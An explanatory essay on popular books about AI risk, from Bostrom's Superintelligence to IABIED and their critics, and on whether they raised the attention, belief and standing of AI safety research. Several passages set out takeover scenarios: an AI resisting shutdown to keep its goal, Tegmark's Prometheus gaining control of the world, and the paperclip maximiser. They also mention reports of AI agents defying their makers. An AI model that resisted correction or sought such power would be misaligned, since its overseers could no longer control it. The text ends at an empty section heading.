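# Popular books on AI risk and the credibility of AI safety research

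## The books, their genres and three meanings of credibility

Since 2013, books for general readers have regularly argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Other authors, most of them writing more recently, reply that the danger is overblown or that talk of it benefits the companies that build AI. The best-known warnings are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025, usually shortened to IABIED), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

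The books' warnings draw on AI safety research, which is work on making AI systems, especially very capable ones, do what people intend and stay under control. Some of this research concerns existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Several of the authors belong to the field and others borrow from it, so people who discover the field in a bookshop learn about it from them. People disagree about whether this has helped or hurt the field's credibility, partly because they use "credibility" to mean different things.

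Nearly all of these are trade books, which are sold to the public in ordinary bookshops and don't have to pass peer review as journal articles do. The lack of required peer review can matter a good deal. In May 2026, for example, the filmmaker Steven Rosenbaum published *The Future of Truth*, about AI's effect on truth. A week later, after an inquiry from The New York Times, he acknowledged that it contained false or misattributed quotations generated by AI tools. A few of the books below are borderline cases because they come from university presses, which normally send manuscripts to outside scholars for review.

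### The argument the warning books share

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, complains in *Human Compatible* (2019; paperback 2020) that AI researchers have always aimed at machines at least as capable as people, but gave little or no thought to what would follow if they succeeded. He thought superhuman AI quite unlikely within the next few years, but he distrusted colleagues who ruled it out. His precedent is Ernest Rutherford, the eminent nuclear physicist, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in September 1933. Leo Szilard read the newspaper report the next morning and then thought of the nuclear chain reaction while out on a walk. Russell argues that the trouble with a superintelligence, a machine that exceeds people in almost every field, would lie in its goals. Engineers have defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives,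 so a more intelligent machine will achieve a badly chosen objective more thoroughly. His everyday example is the software that picks posts for social media users, whose makers want clicks. The software can get them by showing people what they already like, but the objective also allows it to shift people towards more predictable tastes.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, go further and hold that sufficiently smart AIs will develop goals of their own. Modern AI systems are trained rather than written line by line. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers or more until the system performs well, and researchers cannot simply read those numbers to learn what the system will pursue. A capable system with the wrong goal then has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve that goal while it is off, and if it plans better than people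 do, their attempts to correct it may fail. The writers differ on what to do about this. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, puts his hope in the one advantage people have, that they move first and can set the starting conditions. Russell would build machines that are uncertain about what people want and so defer to them. Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build superintelligence at all. All of them describe a chain of events that *may* happen, and much of their disagreement is over how likely each step is.

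### Who wrote them, and for whom

Kevin Warwick, a British cybernetics professor, called a machine takeover all but inevitable in *March of the Machines* in 1997. The present run of popular books on AI risk starts with *Our Final Invention*, by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, which came out in October 2013. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed nine months later and had far more influence. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to the subject, credits Bostrom's book with first making the case to the public, which is wrong by date.

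Readers trust a philosopher, a scientist and a company founder for different reasons, so a book's genre affects its credibility. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is a dense treatise of analytic philosophy, though its publisher aimed it at both "the academic and popular mainstream". AISafety.info lists it among the books for people who want to "get into the weeds" and warns that it predates the dominance of deep learning, the training method behind today's systems.

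The scientists wrote expositions, and they had already made their reputations in other work. Max Tegmark, who wrote *Life 3.0*, is a cosmologist. Russell co-wrote one of the leading AI textbooks, as Five Books' *Artificial Intelligence/AI Books* (2026) notes when recommending *Human Compatible* to non-specialists. Russell recalls that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers". He first tried out his ideas in public in November 2013, speaking to an audience of mostly retired nonscientists at an art museum in south London.

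Journalists approached the subject through the people involved. In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, Tom Chivers explains the arguments and also describes the community of safety researchers, which makes his book unusually relevant to what outsiders think of them. For *The Alignment Problem*, which AISafety.info recommends to readers with some interest in machine learning, Brian Christian interviewed many of the engineers and scientists working on the problem. The latest such book is *The AGI Chronicles*, by the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, published in October 2026. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas.) Its British publisher advertises it as not a "futurist manifesto" or an "academic chin-stroker", among other things. It is a history of the companies and their people, but Roose ends it worried about AI systems, writing that "we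 are running out of time to align them with our values" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews, 2026).

*The Coming Wave*, by Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar, is a warning from an executive. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, so he has both inside knowledge and a stake in the outcome. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) is a manifesto. Its title is its conclusion, and it was written to make readers act on it. Barrat published a second warning, *The Intelligence Explosion*, on the same day as IABIED, 16 September 2025.

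The critics are a varied group. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI Snake Oil*, try to separate AI that works from AI that cannot. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the term "artificial intelligence" as misleading. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* is a reported history of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology activist, joined them in 2026 with *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, his central image contrasts a centaur, a person whom a machine assists, with a reverse centaur, a person who has to serve as the machine's assistant. Doctorow is also scornful of the safety movement, which led one admirer with some safety training to write a rebuttal, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*.

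Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*, also from 2026, is harder to classify by genre. Lovely, a journalist, takes the risk of extinction seriously and blames the AI industry's economics for it. In *Help me launch Obsolete*, a post to supporters, Lovely (2026) says the book is for newcomers, "especially skeptics and lefties", and for people who already work on AI risk. He hopes it can do for AI what *Silent Spring* did for environmentalism. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) describes it as political economy seen from above, in contrast to Sarah O'Connor's *We Are Not Machines*, which follows workers.

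| Genre | Book | Author | Year | Publisher | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher's treatise | *Superintelligence* | Nick Bostrom | 2014 | Oxford University Press | Academics and determined general readers |
| Scientist's exposition | *Life 3.0* | Max Tegmark | 2017 | Knopf; Allen Lane (UK) | General readers of popular science |
| Scientist's exposition | *Human Compatible* | Stuart Russell | 2019 | Viking | Readers with no technical training |
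| Journalist's account | *Our Final Invention* | James Barrat | 2013 | Thomas Dunne Books | General readers |
| Journalist's account | *The AI Does Not Hate You* | Tom Chivers | 2019 | Weidenfeld & Nicolson | Newcomers curious about the ideas and the people |
| Journalist's account | *The Alignment Problem* | Brian Christian | 2020 | W. W. Norton | Readers with some interest in machine learning |
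| Journalist's account | *The AGI Chronicles* | Kevin Roose | 2026 | Farrar, Straus and Giroux | General readers of narrative journalism |
| Executive's warning | *The Coming Wave* | Mustafa Suleyman with Michael Bhaskar | 2023 | Crown; Bodley Head (UK) | General, business and policy readers |
| Manifesto | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | 2025 | Little, Brown | The general public |
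| Critic's book | *AI Snake Oil* | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 2024 | Princeton University Press | People who must judge claims about AI |
| Critic's book | *The AI Con* | Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | 2025 | Harper; Bodley Head (UK) | Readers who want to resist the industry |
| Critic's book | *Empire of AI* | Karen Hao | 2025 | Penguin Press | General readers of reportage |
| Critic's book | *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* | Cory Doctorow | 2026 | MCD | Workers and users of AI tools |
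| Political book | *Obsolete* | Garrison Lovely | 2026 | OR Books and Nation Books | Sceptics, the left, people in AI safety |

### Attention, belief and standing

Someone who says a book "made AI risk credible" could mean any of three things. *Attention* is how much people discuss a subject, *belief* is how many people think its claims are true, and *standing* is how much people respect the competence of those who study it.

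One kind of credibility can rise while another falls. A legislator's aide who has never thought about AI might pick up IABIED because of its title and finish it persuaded that superintelligence would be dangerous and that someone should regulate it. She might also decide that two men who claim to know that everyone will die are cranks, and when her office needs a witness for a hearing, call a professor of electrical engineering with no interest in safety. Attention and belief would have gone up, but the standing of safety researchers would have gone down. Conversely, a reader of Chivers might come away thinking the researchers are clever and careful but mistaken.

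Real readers show parts of this pattern. Joseph Guyer, who writes online, showed belief when he called IABIED the book that made him take the risk seriously, in the title of *The Neglected Read #4*. The reviewer in India's World's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also accepts the warning, describing AI development as an experiment with "no undo button", but holds that whether the authors' certainty is justified "matters less". This reviewer believes the claim without settling whether to trust the judgement of the people making it. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, begins with the title, which he finds "hyperbolic", and notes that he read the book even though it was not on his reading list.

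Authors know about the tension. Darren McKee had to defend the dramatic cover of his 2023 beginner's guide, *Uncontrollable*, to readers in the safety community. In *Announcing New Beginner-friendly Book on AI Safety and Risk*, McKee (2023) replied that a cover has to be compelling and that the facts are alarming, and added, "The inside is more nuanced and cautious." Such a cover attracts attention but may hurt the book's standing with people who never open it. Lovely, by contrast, had looked for modest proposals that would not get him "written off as naive", but then decided that by trying to seem serious he was failing to be serious.

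Credibility also depends on who is being judged and by whom. Lawmakers may respect a researcher whom other computer scientists ignore, and the public may not distinguish safety researchers from executives who voice similar fears. In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, a review of Roose, Bacharach (2026) writes that people are "deeply and rightly suspicious" of an industry whose leaders are "by turns messianic and apocalyptic". He is criticizing the executives, but a reader could easily extend the suspicion to anyone who talks about doom.

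### What sales, reviews, citations, polls and experiments can show

Sales capture only part of the attention a book receives. Publishers Weekly's *Print Book Sales Rose Slightly in 2025* gives a total of 762.4 million print copies for the year, counting the outlets that report to the tracking service Circana BookScan. That figure excludes e-books, audiobooks and library loans. Bestseller lists are less precise because they rank books within one week without giving the number of copies sold, so the "instant New York Times bestseller" label on Roose's book is weak evidence of how many people own it. People who own a book also haven't necessarily read it. The press quotations that one bookseller prints for *Superintelligence* include "improbable bestseller" and, from the Sunday Telegraph, "a damn hard read".

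If a warning book sold 100,000 copies in the United States and every buyer read it and was persuaded, the share of the country's roughly 270 million adults who accept its argument would rise by about 0.04 percentage points, too little for an opinion poll to detect. Even persuading a million people would raise it by less than half a point. If books have moved public opinion, they have done so mostly through the journalists, officials and podcast hosts who read them and then talked about them to a wider audience.

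Reviews are better evidence on belief and standing, since a reviewer can praise one thing and fault another. Publishers Weekly's 2026 review of *The God Test*, a book on AI by the journalist Robert Wright, commends the overview and calls the solutions "overly simplistic". But reviewers are few, editors choose them, and most are not specialists. Kirkus Reviews calls Roose's book the best single explainer of how AI came about, but the same review wrongly expands AGI as "artificial generative intelligence". An author's list of press coverage deserves even more caution. The website for *Obsolete* displays the logos of a dozen outlets under "As seen in", but the Bloomberg and MIT Technology Review articles behind two of them date from 2025, before the book was out.

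Citations in scholarly work come closer to showing what researchers think. But a raw count measures only attention, since a paper that attacks Bostrom adds as much to his total as one that builds on his work. Learning about belief or standing requires reading the citing sentences. Counts can also miss influence, because a researcher may take an idea from a popular book and cite a technical paper for it, or cite nothing.

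Pollsters can measure both belief and standing, but they usually need a separate question for each. "Could AI threaten humanity?" measures belief, while "Do you trust AI safety researchers to know what they are talking about?" measures standing. A high score on the first question does not show that people trust the researchers. A single poll also cannot identify what changed people's minds. Comparing polls from before and after a book's publication does not solve this problem, because other things happen in the same weeks. The CBS News report *Kevin Roose on AI* (2026) covered Roose's book but opened with a "barrage of reports" about AI agents defying their makers, so any rise in worry that October could have come from the agents. The publication date can also be unclear. Lovely's launch post promised copies of *Obsolete* from the publisher in May 2026 and wide release on 23 June, while one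 bookseller lists a publication date of 29 September.

Only an experiment deals with this problem properly. Researchers randomly assign people to read a passage from a warning book or a passage about something else, then ask both groups the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the text. But the conditions are unrealistic, because participants are paid to read a few pages and answer minutes later, whereas the book's actual buyers chose it and had weeks to argue about it with friends. Such an experiment also misses people who only heard the book's title on the news, and by the arithmetic above those are nearly everyone.

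## The view that books gave AI risk its standing

The case that *Superintelligence* made AI risk respectable rests on history, because nobody ran such an experiment on the book. Its supporters give roughly this account. Before 2014 the people who warned about superintelligent machines were mostly futurists and the staff of a few small non-profits, and AI researchers lost nothing by ignoring them. In July 2014 an Oxford philosopher set out the argument in a dense, careful book from a university press. Famous people recommended it, and six months later leading AI researchers signed a public letter about safety. Within days of the letter Elon Musk paid for a research programme, and a large foundation joined in. By the summer of 2015 computer scientists at Berkeley and Oxford had grants to work on the problem.

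According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile by Khatchadourian (2015), Bostrom thought academics avoided the subject because it had "been occupied by cranks" and they feared being taken for cranks too. Khatchadourian wrote that the contribution of Bostrom's book was to "impose the rigors of analytic philosophy on a messy corpus of ideas", though he did not find it deeply original. If that is right, the book mattered because it made existing ideas safe for serious people to discuss.

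### From a university press to a research budget

In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal *Futures*, Miles Brundage (2015) found Bostrom's academic treatment in *Superintelligence* clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than earlier writing on the subject, which consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books such as Barrat's. He concluded that Bostrom had demolished what the book calls the "null hypothesis", the view that people need not take the future risks of AI seriously today.

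Brundage did not think Bostrom had shown that a single AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world, and he cited three reasons for doubt. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence is many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it. Katja Grace, a researcher at MIRI, found surprisingly little evidence that extra funding speeds up a technology. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that complexity might limit how intelligent machines can become, which could also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than people but are not superintelligent. Brundage also complained that the book offers few concrete proposals. He still respected the work, and a subject needs critics like him before it can become an academic field.

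Elon Musk told his Twitter followers that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Bill Gates also recommended the book, and said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Stuart Russell's praise probably counted for more among computer scientists, since many of them had learned AI from his textbook. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, published Russell's statement that the book "marks the beginning of a new era", along with praise from the astrophysicist Martin Rees and the physicist Max Tegmark.

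These last three already took AI risk seriously. Russell had lectured on the danger in November 2013, and Rees and Tegmark each helped to found an institute that works on existential risk. Their endorsements are evidence that eminent people were willing to support the book publicly, but not that it changed their minds.

Those two institutes, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Future of Life Institute, held a private conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at which Bostrom spoke. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of both institutes, paid for it, according to *The future of artificial intelligence*, a post from CRASSH, a Cambridge research centre. The conference led to an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter had more than 70 signatories on 11 January, according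 to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, and all three founders of DeepMind.

Four days later Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Nearly 300 teams applied for grants. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that in July the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million, an average of roughly $190,000 each. Three of the projects were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement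 of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional society, would study how a system can notice that it is in a situation it can't handle. MIRI won a grant to work on superintelligence. Some awards were much smaller than the average. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced one of $49,310, enough for a part-time researcher for a year.

About $1.2 million of the total came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes the programme as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on AI safety. The president of the AAAI and one of his predecessors, Manuela Veloso, both took grants, although money from a man who had compared AI to nuclear weapons might have embarrassed a professor a few years earlier. But GiveWell noted that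 some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds and that deep learning, then the most exciting area of AI, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. It suspected that having to write long proposals for modest sums had put people off.

The events in the story all happened in the right order, but it is harder to establish that each caused the next. The link between the book and the letter is the weakest. The letter mentions neither Bostrom's book nor superintelligence. It calls for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", and cites as precedent an AAAI panel from 2008–09, years before the book. People could sign it because they worried about extinction or because they wanted self-driving cars to work properly. Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, signed it even though he dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein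 complex".

In GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that they did not know how many of the letter's signatories thought losing control of advanced AI was worth researching. If the signatories did think so, that was a reason to take the risk more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without engaging with the question, which also concerned the staff because the people best placed to examine the danger were not examining it. The staff found reason for concern in both cases, so the letter can't have been much of a test of whether concern was warranted.

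### What Oxford claimed for the book

The most detailed statement of the book's influence comes from Bostrom's own employer, the University of Oxford. *AI* is a case study that Oxford's philosophers submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research. The assessors grade both publications and "impact", meaning effects outside academia. Impact made up a quarter of each department's result that year, and the public funding bodies use the results to share out research money. The figures in the case study may all be correct, but Oxford wrote it to earn credit and had every reason to find as much impact as it could and trace it back to the book.

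Oxford reports that the book has sold over 250,000 copies worldwide and been translated into 31 languages, which is extraordinary for a treatise of analytic philosophy. It also reports that dozens of people said publicly that the book had changed how they saw AI risk, including one who wanted to change fields and work on the control problem. The novelist Jude Mace credited the book with starting her interest in the subject. Even a hundred people who said this would be only one in every 2,500 buyers, although most readers who change their minds don't say so publicly.

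The boldest claim about the book's reach is Oxford's, that *Superintelligence* "has reached over 7,000,000 people". Oxford added 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on TED's site to 2.2 million on YouTube, as of October 2020. This is a total of views, not people, so if the average viewer played the talk twice, the audience was 3.5 million. Some viewers may have given up after a minute, and none need have opened the book. Bostrom gave the talk in March 2015, two months after the open letter and Musk's gift, so its popularity cannot explain either.

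The claims about policy mostly concern Bostrom's institute. A House of Commons committee called for a standing commission on AI after Bostrom's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt gave evidence in 2016. Bostrom testified to a House of Lords committee in October 2017, and Oxford credits his testimony and the institute's written evidence with two recommendations: that applicants for AI research grants should show awareness of how others might misuse their work, and that PhD places in AI and machine learning should get more funding. The extra places would also train more people to build the systems Bostrom worries about. The book may have helped to get the two men invited, but Oxford offers no evidence that it did.

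According to the case study, Brundage joined Bostrom's institute in July 2016, less than a year after his review appeared. This is some evidence that the book drew talented people into the field, though he may have been a sympathetic reader from the start.

Oxford's best evidence is about money. It reports that Open Philanthropy had committed $114,813,767 since 2015 to projects on the risks of advanced AI. By comparison, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2015. Oxford says that Open Philanthropy recommended *Superintelligence* to readers when it explained its interest in AI, and that its chief executive named the book as one reason he came to think the risk important. It also quotes an October 2020 email in which a programme officer called the Future of Humanity Institute an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". The officer's praise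 was partly for Bostrom's work on "astronomical waste", an argument about the enormous value of the long-run future that he had made in a paper years earlier. Some of the influence that Oxford describes therefore came from his academic writing.

### Why Open Philanthropy changed its mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, the chief executive, Holden Karnofsky (2016), mentions the reception of *Superintelligence* as one of several reasons for changing his mind. A longer companion piece, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives the history and the weight he put on each reason.

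Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, from people who admired Yudkowsky. He found the topic fascinating and could see the logic, but hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views. He inferred that the experts probably had a good counterargument and weren't bothering to state it. By 2012 he had a guess at the counterargument. MIRI's arguments assumed that advanced AI would be an "agent", which pursues goals by acting in the world, but engineers might instead build "tools", which work out an answer and leave people to decide what to do with it.

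Karnofsky skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though "more clearly and carefully stated". He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, and Russell agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Friends in AI research told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. The published criticisms did not persuade Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools and agents. For years he had assumed that a strong hidden rebuttal existed, but apparently it did not. He called the book's publication and reception the "most dramatic update" on this question, and the Puerto Rico conference "another major update".

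This supports the view that the book gave AI risk its standing. Oxford listed the book as only one of Karnofsky's reasons, which if anything understated its role. But Karnofsky had known the argument for seven years, and he was moved by how other people reacted to it. MIRI had been making the same case "without much success". Bostrom made it with more care and clarity, and his Oxford post and university press publisher probably helped. Karnofsky's experience also distinguishes belief from standing, since he had withheld belief because the people making the claim had so little standing.

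He also describes influences other than the book. He began to change his mind in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. Open Philanthropy started looking into the subject in January 2014. In June, before the book was out, he wrote that his best guess was that useful work was going undone, and that if so he hoped to make it a priority. He also credits the rise of deep learning, which made tools look harder to build and agents easier, improvements at MIRI, and his growing respect for effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

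The book's success even gave him a reason not to fund the field, because Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, and after the praise, the letter and Musk's gift he wondered whether this one still qualified. During 2015 he examined the field more closely and changed his mind about how soon very powerful AI might arrive. The following year, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the foundation was placing a larger "bet" on AI risk than on any of its other causes. *Superintelligence* can't be credited with the whole $114.8 million, but without the book the money would probably have come later, and perhaps in smaller amounts.

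### What else happened in those years

Deep learning is the most serious rival explanation because it can account for the timing. During the AAAI panel of 2008–09, researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI. They were mostly sceptical of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine improves itself faster and faster. Bart Selman, who co-chaired the panel, told Khatchadourian that the mood was "it's not going to happen". Selman and Eric Horvitz, who had organized the meeting, both signed the open letter in 2015.

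In between, computers had become much better at recognizing images and speech. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT predicted that machines wouldn't be able to describe the contents of a picture for at least another twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that could caption a photograph "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Russell said that nearly all his contemporaries had seen progress they didn't expect. People who have just seen a machine do something they thought was decades away will listen more patiently to a philosopher who asks what happens if progress continues.

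Barrat's *Our Final Invention* gave a similar warning during the same deep learning boom, and MIRI's essays were free online throughout, but neither won over the audience that Bostrom's book did. This suggests that the book's quality and authority mattered as well as the boom. But Bostrom had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, with an Oxford institute behind him from 2005, and his audience had been mainly other futurists. Most likely, researchers would not have paid attention to the book without the boom, and the boom alone would have made them take AI more seriously but not directed them to this particular danger.

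Stephen Hawking's warnings are harder to weigh. Khatchadourian lists him among the physicists who "echoed" *Superintelligence*, but Hawking had already co-authored a newspaper article about the dangers of AI with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. It appeared on 1 May 2014, two months before the book came out. Hawking was far more famous than Bostrom, and he probably did more than the book to bring the subject to people who would never read philosophy. But he hadn't written a detailed argument that AI researchers could respond to.

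The organizations deserve more credit than they usually get. When the book appeared, the Future of Humanity Institute had been at work for about nine years, and MIRI, which started in 2000 under another name, for about fourteen. Some concern about safety had also reached the industry, since Google had already bought DeepMind on the condition that an ethics board would oversee DeepMind's research as it got closer to its goal. Institutes organized the Puerto Rico conference, drafted the letter and ran the grants. CSER (2015) reported that Musk advised CSER and attended the conference before he gave his $10 million. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) says the Future of Life Institute "in part won over" Karnofsky, and also reports his foundation's next grant, for a new research centre under Russell.

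Many of these people also knew each other. GiveWell disclosed these ties when it explained its 2015 grant. One of its analysts had worked at Bostrom's institute and was still an associate there, another had been MIRI's executive director, and two more shared a house with Nate Soares, who had taken over at MIRI. Karnofsky's long resistance shows that friendship alone was not enough to get money. Still, a foundation whose staff move in the same circles as the author is more likely than most to read his book closely and to like it, so its support is weaker evidence of the book's standing with strangers.

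The book's ideas also spread through other people's summaries. Tim Urban, who writes the popular blog Wait But Why, published two long posts in 2015 that largely summarize Bostrom for lay readers, and GiveWell recommended them to people who wanted something shorter. A forum post from the time, *The AI revolution*, reports 22,000 social media shares for the first part alone. Bostrom's sales figures don't include Urban's readers, so in this case they understate the book's reach.

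### The founders who agreed with the book

*Superintelligence* also impressed people who went on to build the technology. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman (2015), then a prominent start-up investor, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book "the best thing I've seen on this topic". Later that year he, Musk and others founded OpenAI.

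In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the technology, monitor the groups developing it and fund safety research. He wrote that good regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because so much might depend on who built the first such machine. This resembles Bostrom's argument that one project could get so far ahead that it could impose its goals on the world. A reader who accepts that argument may conclude that nobody should build the machine, or that he should be the one to build it. When OpenAI launched, Altman described an AI that would be "freely available to everyone, not a single entity", as quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, which sounds like a response to the same fear.

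The evidence shows that Altman read *Superintelligence*, believed its warning and started OpenAI within the year, and that another founder recommended the book and paid most of the company's early bills. It does not establish that the book created OpenAI. Altman had studied AI at Stanford, and he wrote that neural networks were already doing better than he had expected. He also thanked Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, for reading drafts, and above all Dario Amodei. Amodei advised Open Philanthropy, had helped to review the safety grant applications, and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Altman could have picked up the argument from any of them. DeepMind's founders started their company several years before the book came out, so it cannot have inspired them to do so.

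This helped the standing of AI risk, because a danger is harder to dismiss as science fiction when the people building the technology say they believe in it. But their belief did not stop them from building it. According to KTVU's *Live updates* on Musk's unsuccessful lawsuit against Altman, Musk put $38 million into OpenAI in its first years, nearly four times what he had given for safety research. Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and by the time of the verdict it was worth $852 billion.

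## The view that the books cost the field researchers' respect

Altman and Karnofsky came to the subject from business and philanthropy, but many people who built AI systems thought it belonged to science fiction and felt that the popular books confirmed this. In his 2015 profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian wrote that the people who saw no problem "tend to work in artificial intelligence", where systems could then barely guide a robot to open a door. MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* quotes a specialist who dreaded outsiders demanding regulation "before their comic-book fantasies come to life". The books invite this comparison because they often use stories to make their arguments.

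### Sparrows, paperclips, gorillas and the Omega Team

Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat. They plan to find an owl egg first and work out how to tame owls later. Scronkfinkle, a one-eyed sparrow, objects that they should learn taming first, but most of the flock flies off to search. The few who stay behind find taming very hard to study without an owl to practise on. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

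The fable teaches a reader in about a page why the order of the work matters. But the sparrows are in danger only because owls eat small birds, as every reader knows. The book has to show that advanced AI is like an owl, and the choice of animal assumes it. People once raised wolves without any theory of taming and ended up with dogs. A working AI researcher will also notice that the fable casts her as one of the sparrows who flew off. Still, it is fair to her in giving the sparrows who stay behind a difficulty that the computer scientist Michael Littman raised in 2015. He compared designing safety measures for an AI nobody yet understood to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the remark and replies that safety researchers have published a good deal since. This shows that the work can be done,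 but not that it will suit the AI that is eventually built.

In the paperclip maximiser, the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI that runs a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it ends up turning the Earth, and then much of the universe, into paperclips. The product is deliberately silly, to show that a machine could destroy people without hating them. Bostrom then tries an obvious fix, asking for exactly one million paperclips. The machine makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly, so it keeps using up resources to check.

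Two general claims support the story. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. His "instrumental convergence thesis" is that some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The first thesis makes a brilliant paperclip-maker possible, but gives no reason to think engineers are likely to build one. The machine can also sound absurd to a researcher, because it is intelligent enough to conquer a planet but apparently can't see what the factory's owner wanted. Bostrom answers that it may understand the owner and carry on regardless, because its goal is to make paperclips and not to please him. This is a good answer, but people who know only the paperclip story don't hear it. In the discussion under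 *AI will empower us, not exterminate us*, a post on a forum popular with safety researchers, one commenter worried that "paperclip-like scenarios" were making it easy for a critic to dismiss the whole problem.

Russell relies more on analogy. In *Human Compatible* he points out that the gorillas' ancestors gave rise to humans, and that the gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. The comparison, which Bostrom also uses, shows that a less intelligent species can lose control of its future. But gorillas did not design people, choose their goals or test early versions of them. Russell illustrates the design problem with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold, got exactly that and starved. Readers see at once how a machine could ruin someone by doing what they asked.

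In Ovid's version, however, the god takes pity on Midas and lets him wash the gift away in a river. Software engineers are used to having a second chance like this, because they release a program, find the mistake and fix it. Russell relies on a version in which Midas doesn't get one. His reason is that a machine would have an incentive to resist correction, but the Midas story is no evidence for that. Allison Berke, who reviewed Bostrom's and Barrat's books for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, used the more ordinary example of programmers who routinely write code they assume is secure and are routinely surprised to find it isn't. She thought people could see how hard it is to build safety into software without imagining a doomsday.

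Tegmark begins *Life 3.0* with a short story about the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that is especially good at designing better AI. Prometheus earns its first money from small online jobs, then produces films, inventions and news channels, and the team uses its growing wealth and influence until it effectively runs the world. Readers who can't see how software on a server could take over anything are given a route that goes through ordinary business. But every step has to work. If there were ten steps, and each had an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole story would have about an 11% chance, even though the details make it feel more likely. (The chance of a takeover by *some* route would be higher.)

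A researcher may well stop at the first step of Tegmark's story, which assumes a machine that can do AI research. In 2017 nobody knew how to build one. But the story does not seem to have given him a reputation as a crank. KUOW's *Terrified of a future where machines rule?* presented him and Oren Etzioni, one of the best-known critics of Bostrom's book, as experts with a "more optimistic view" than Musk's. IABIED also contains an invented scenario.

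### Bostrom goes to Phoenix

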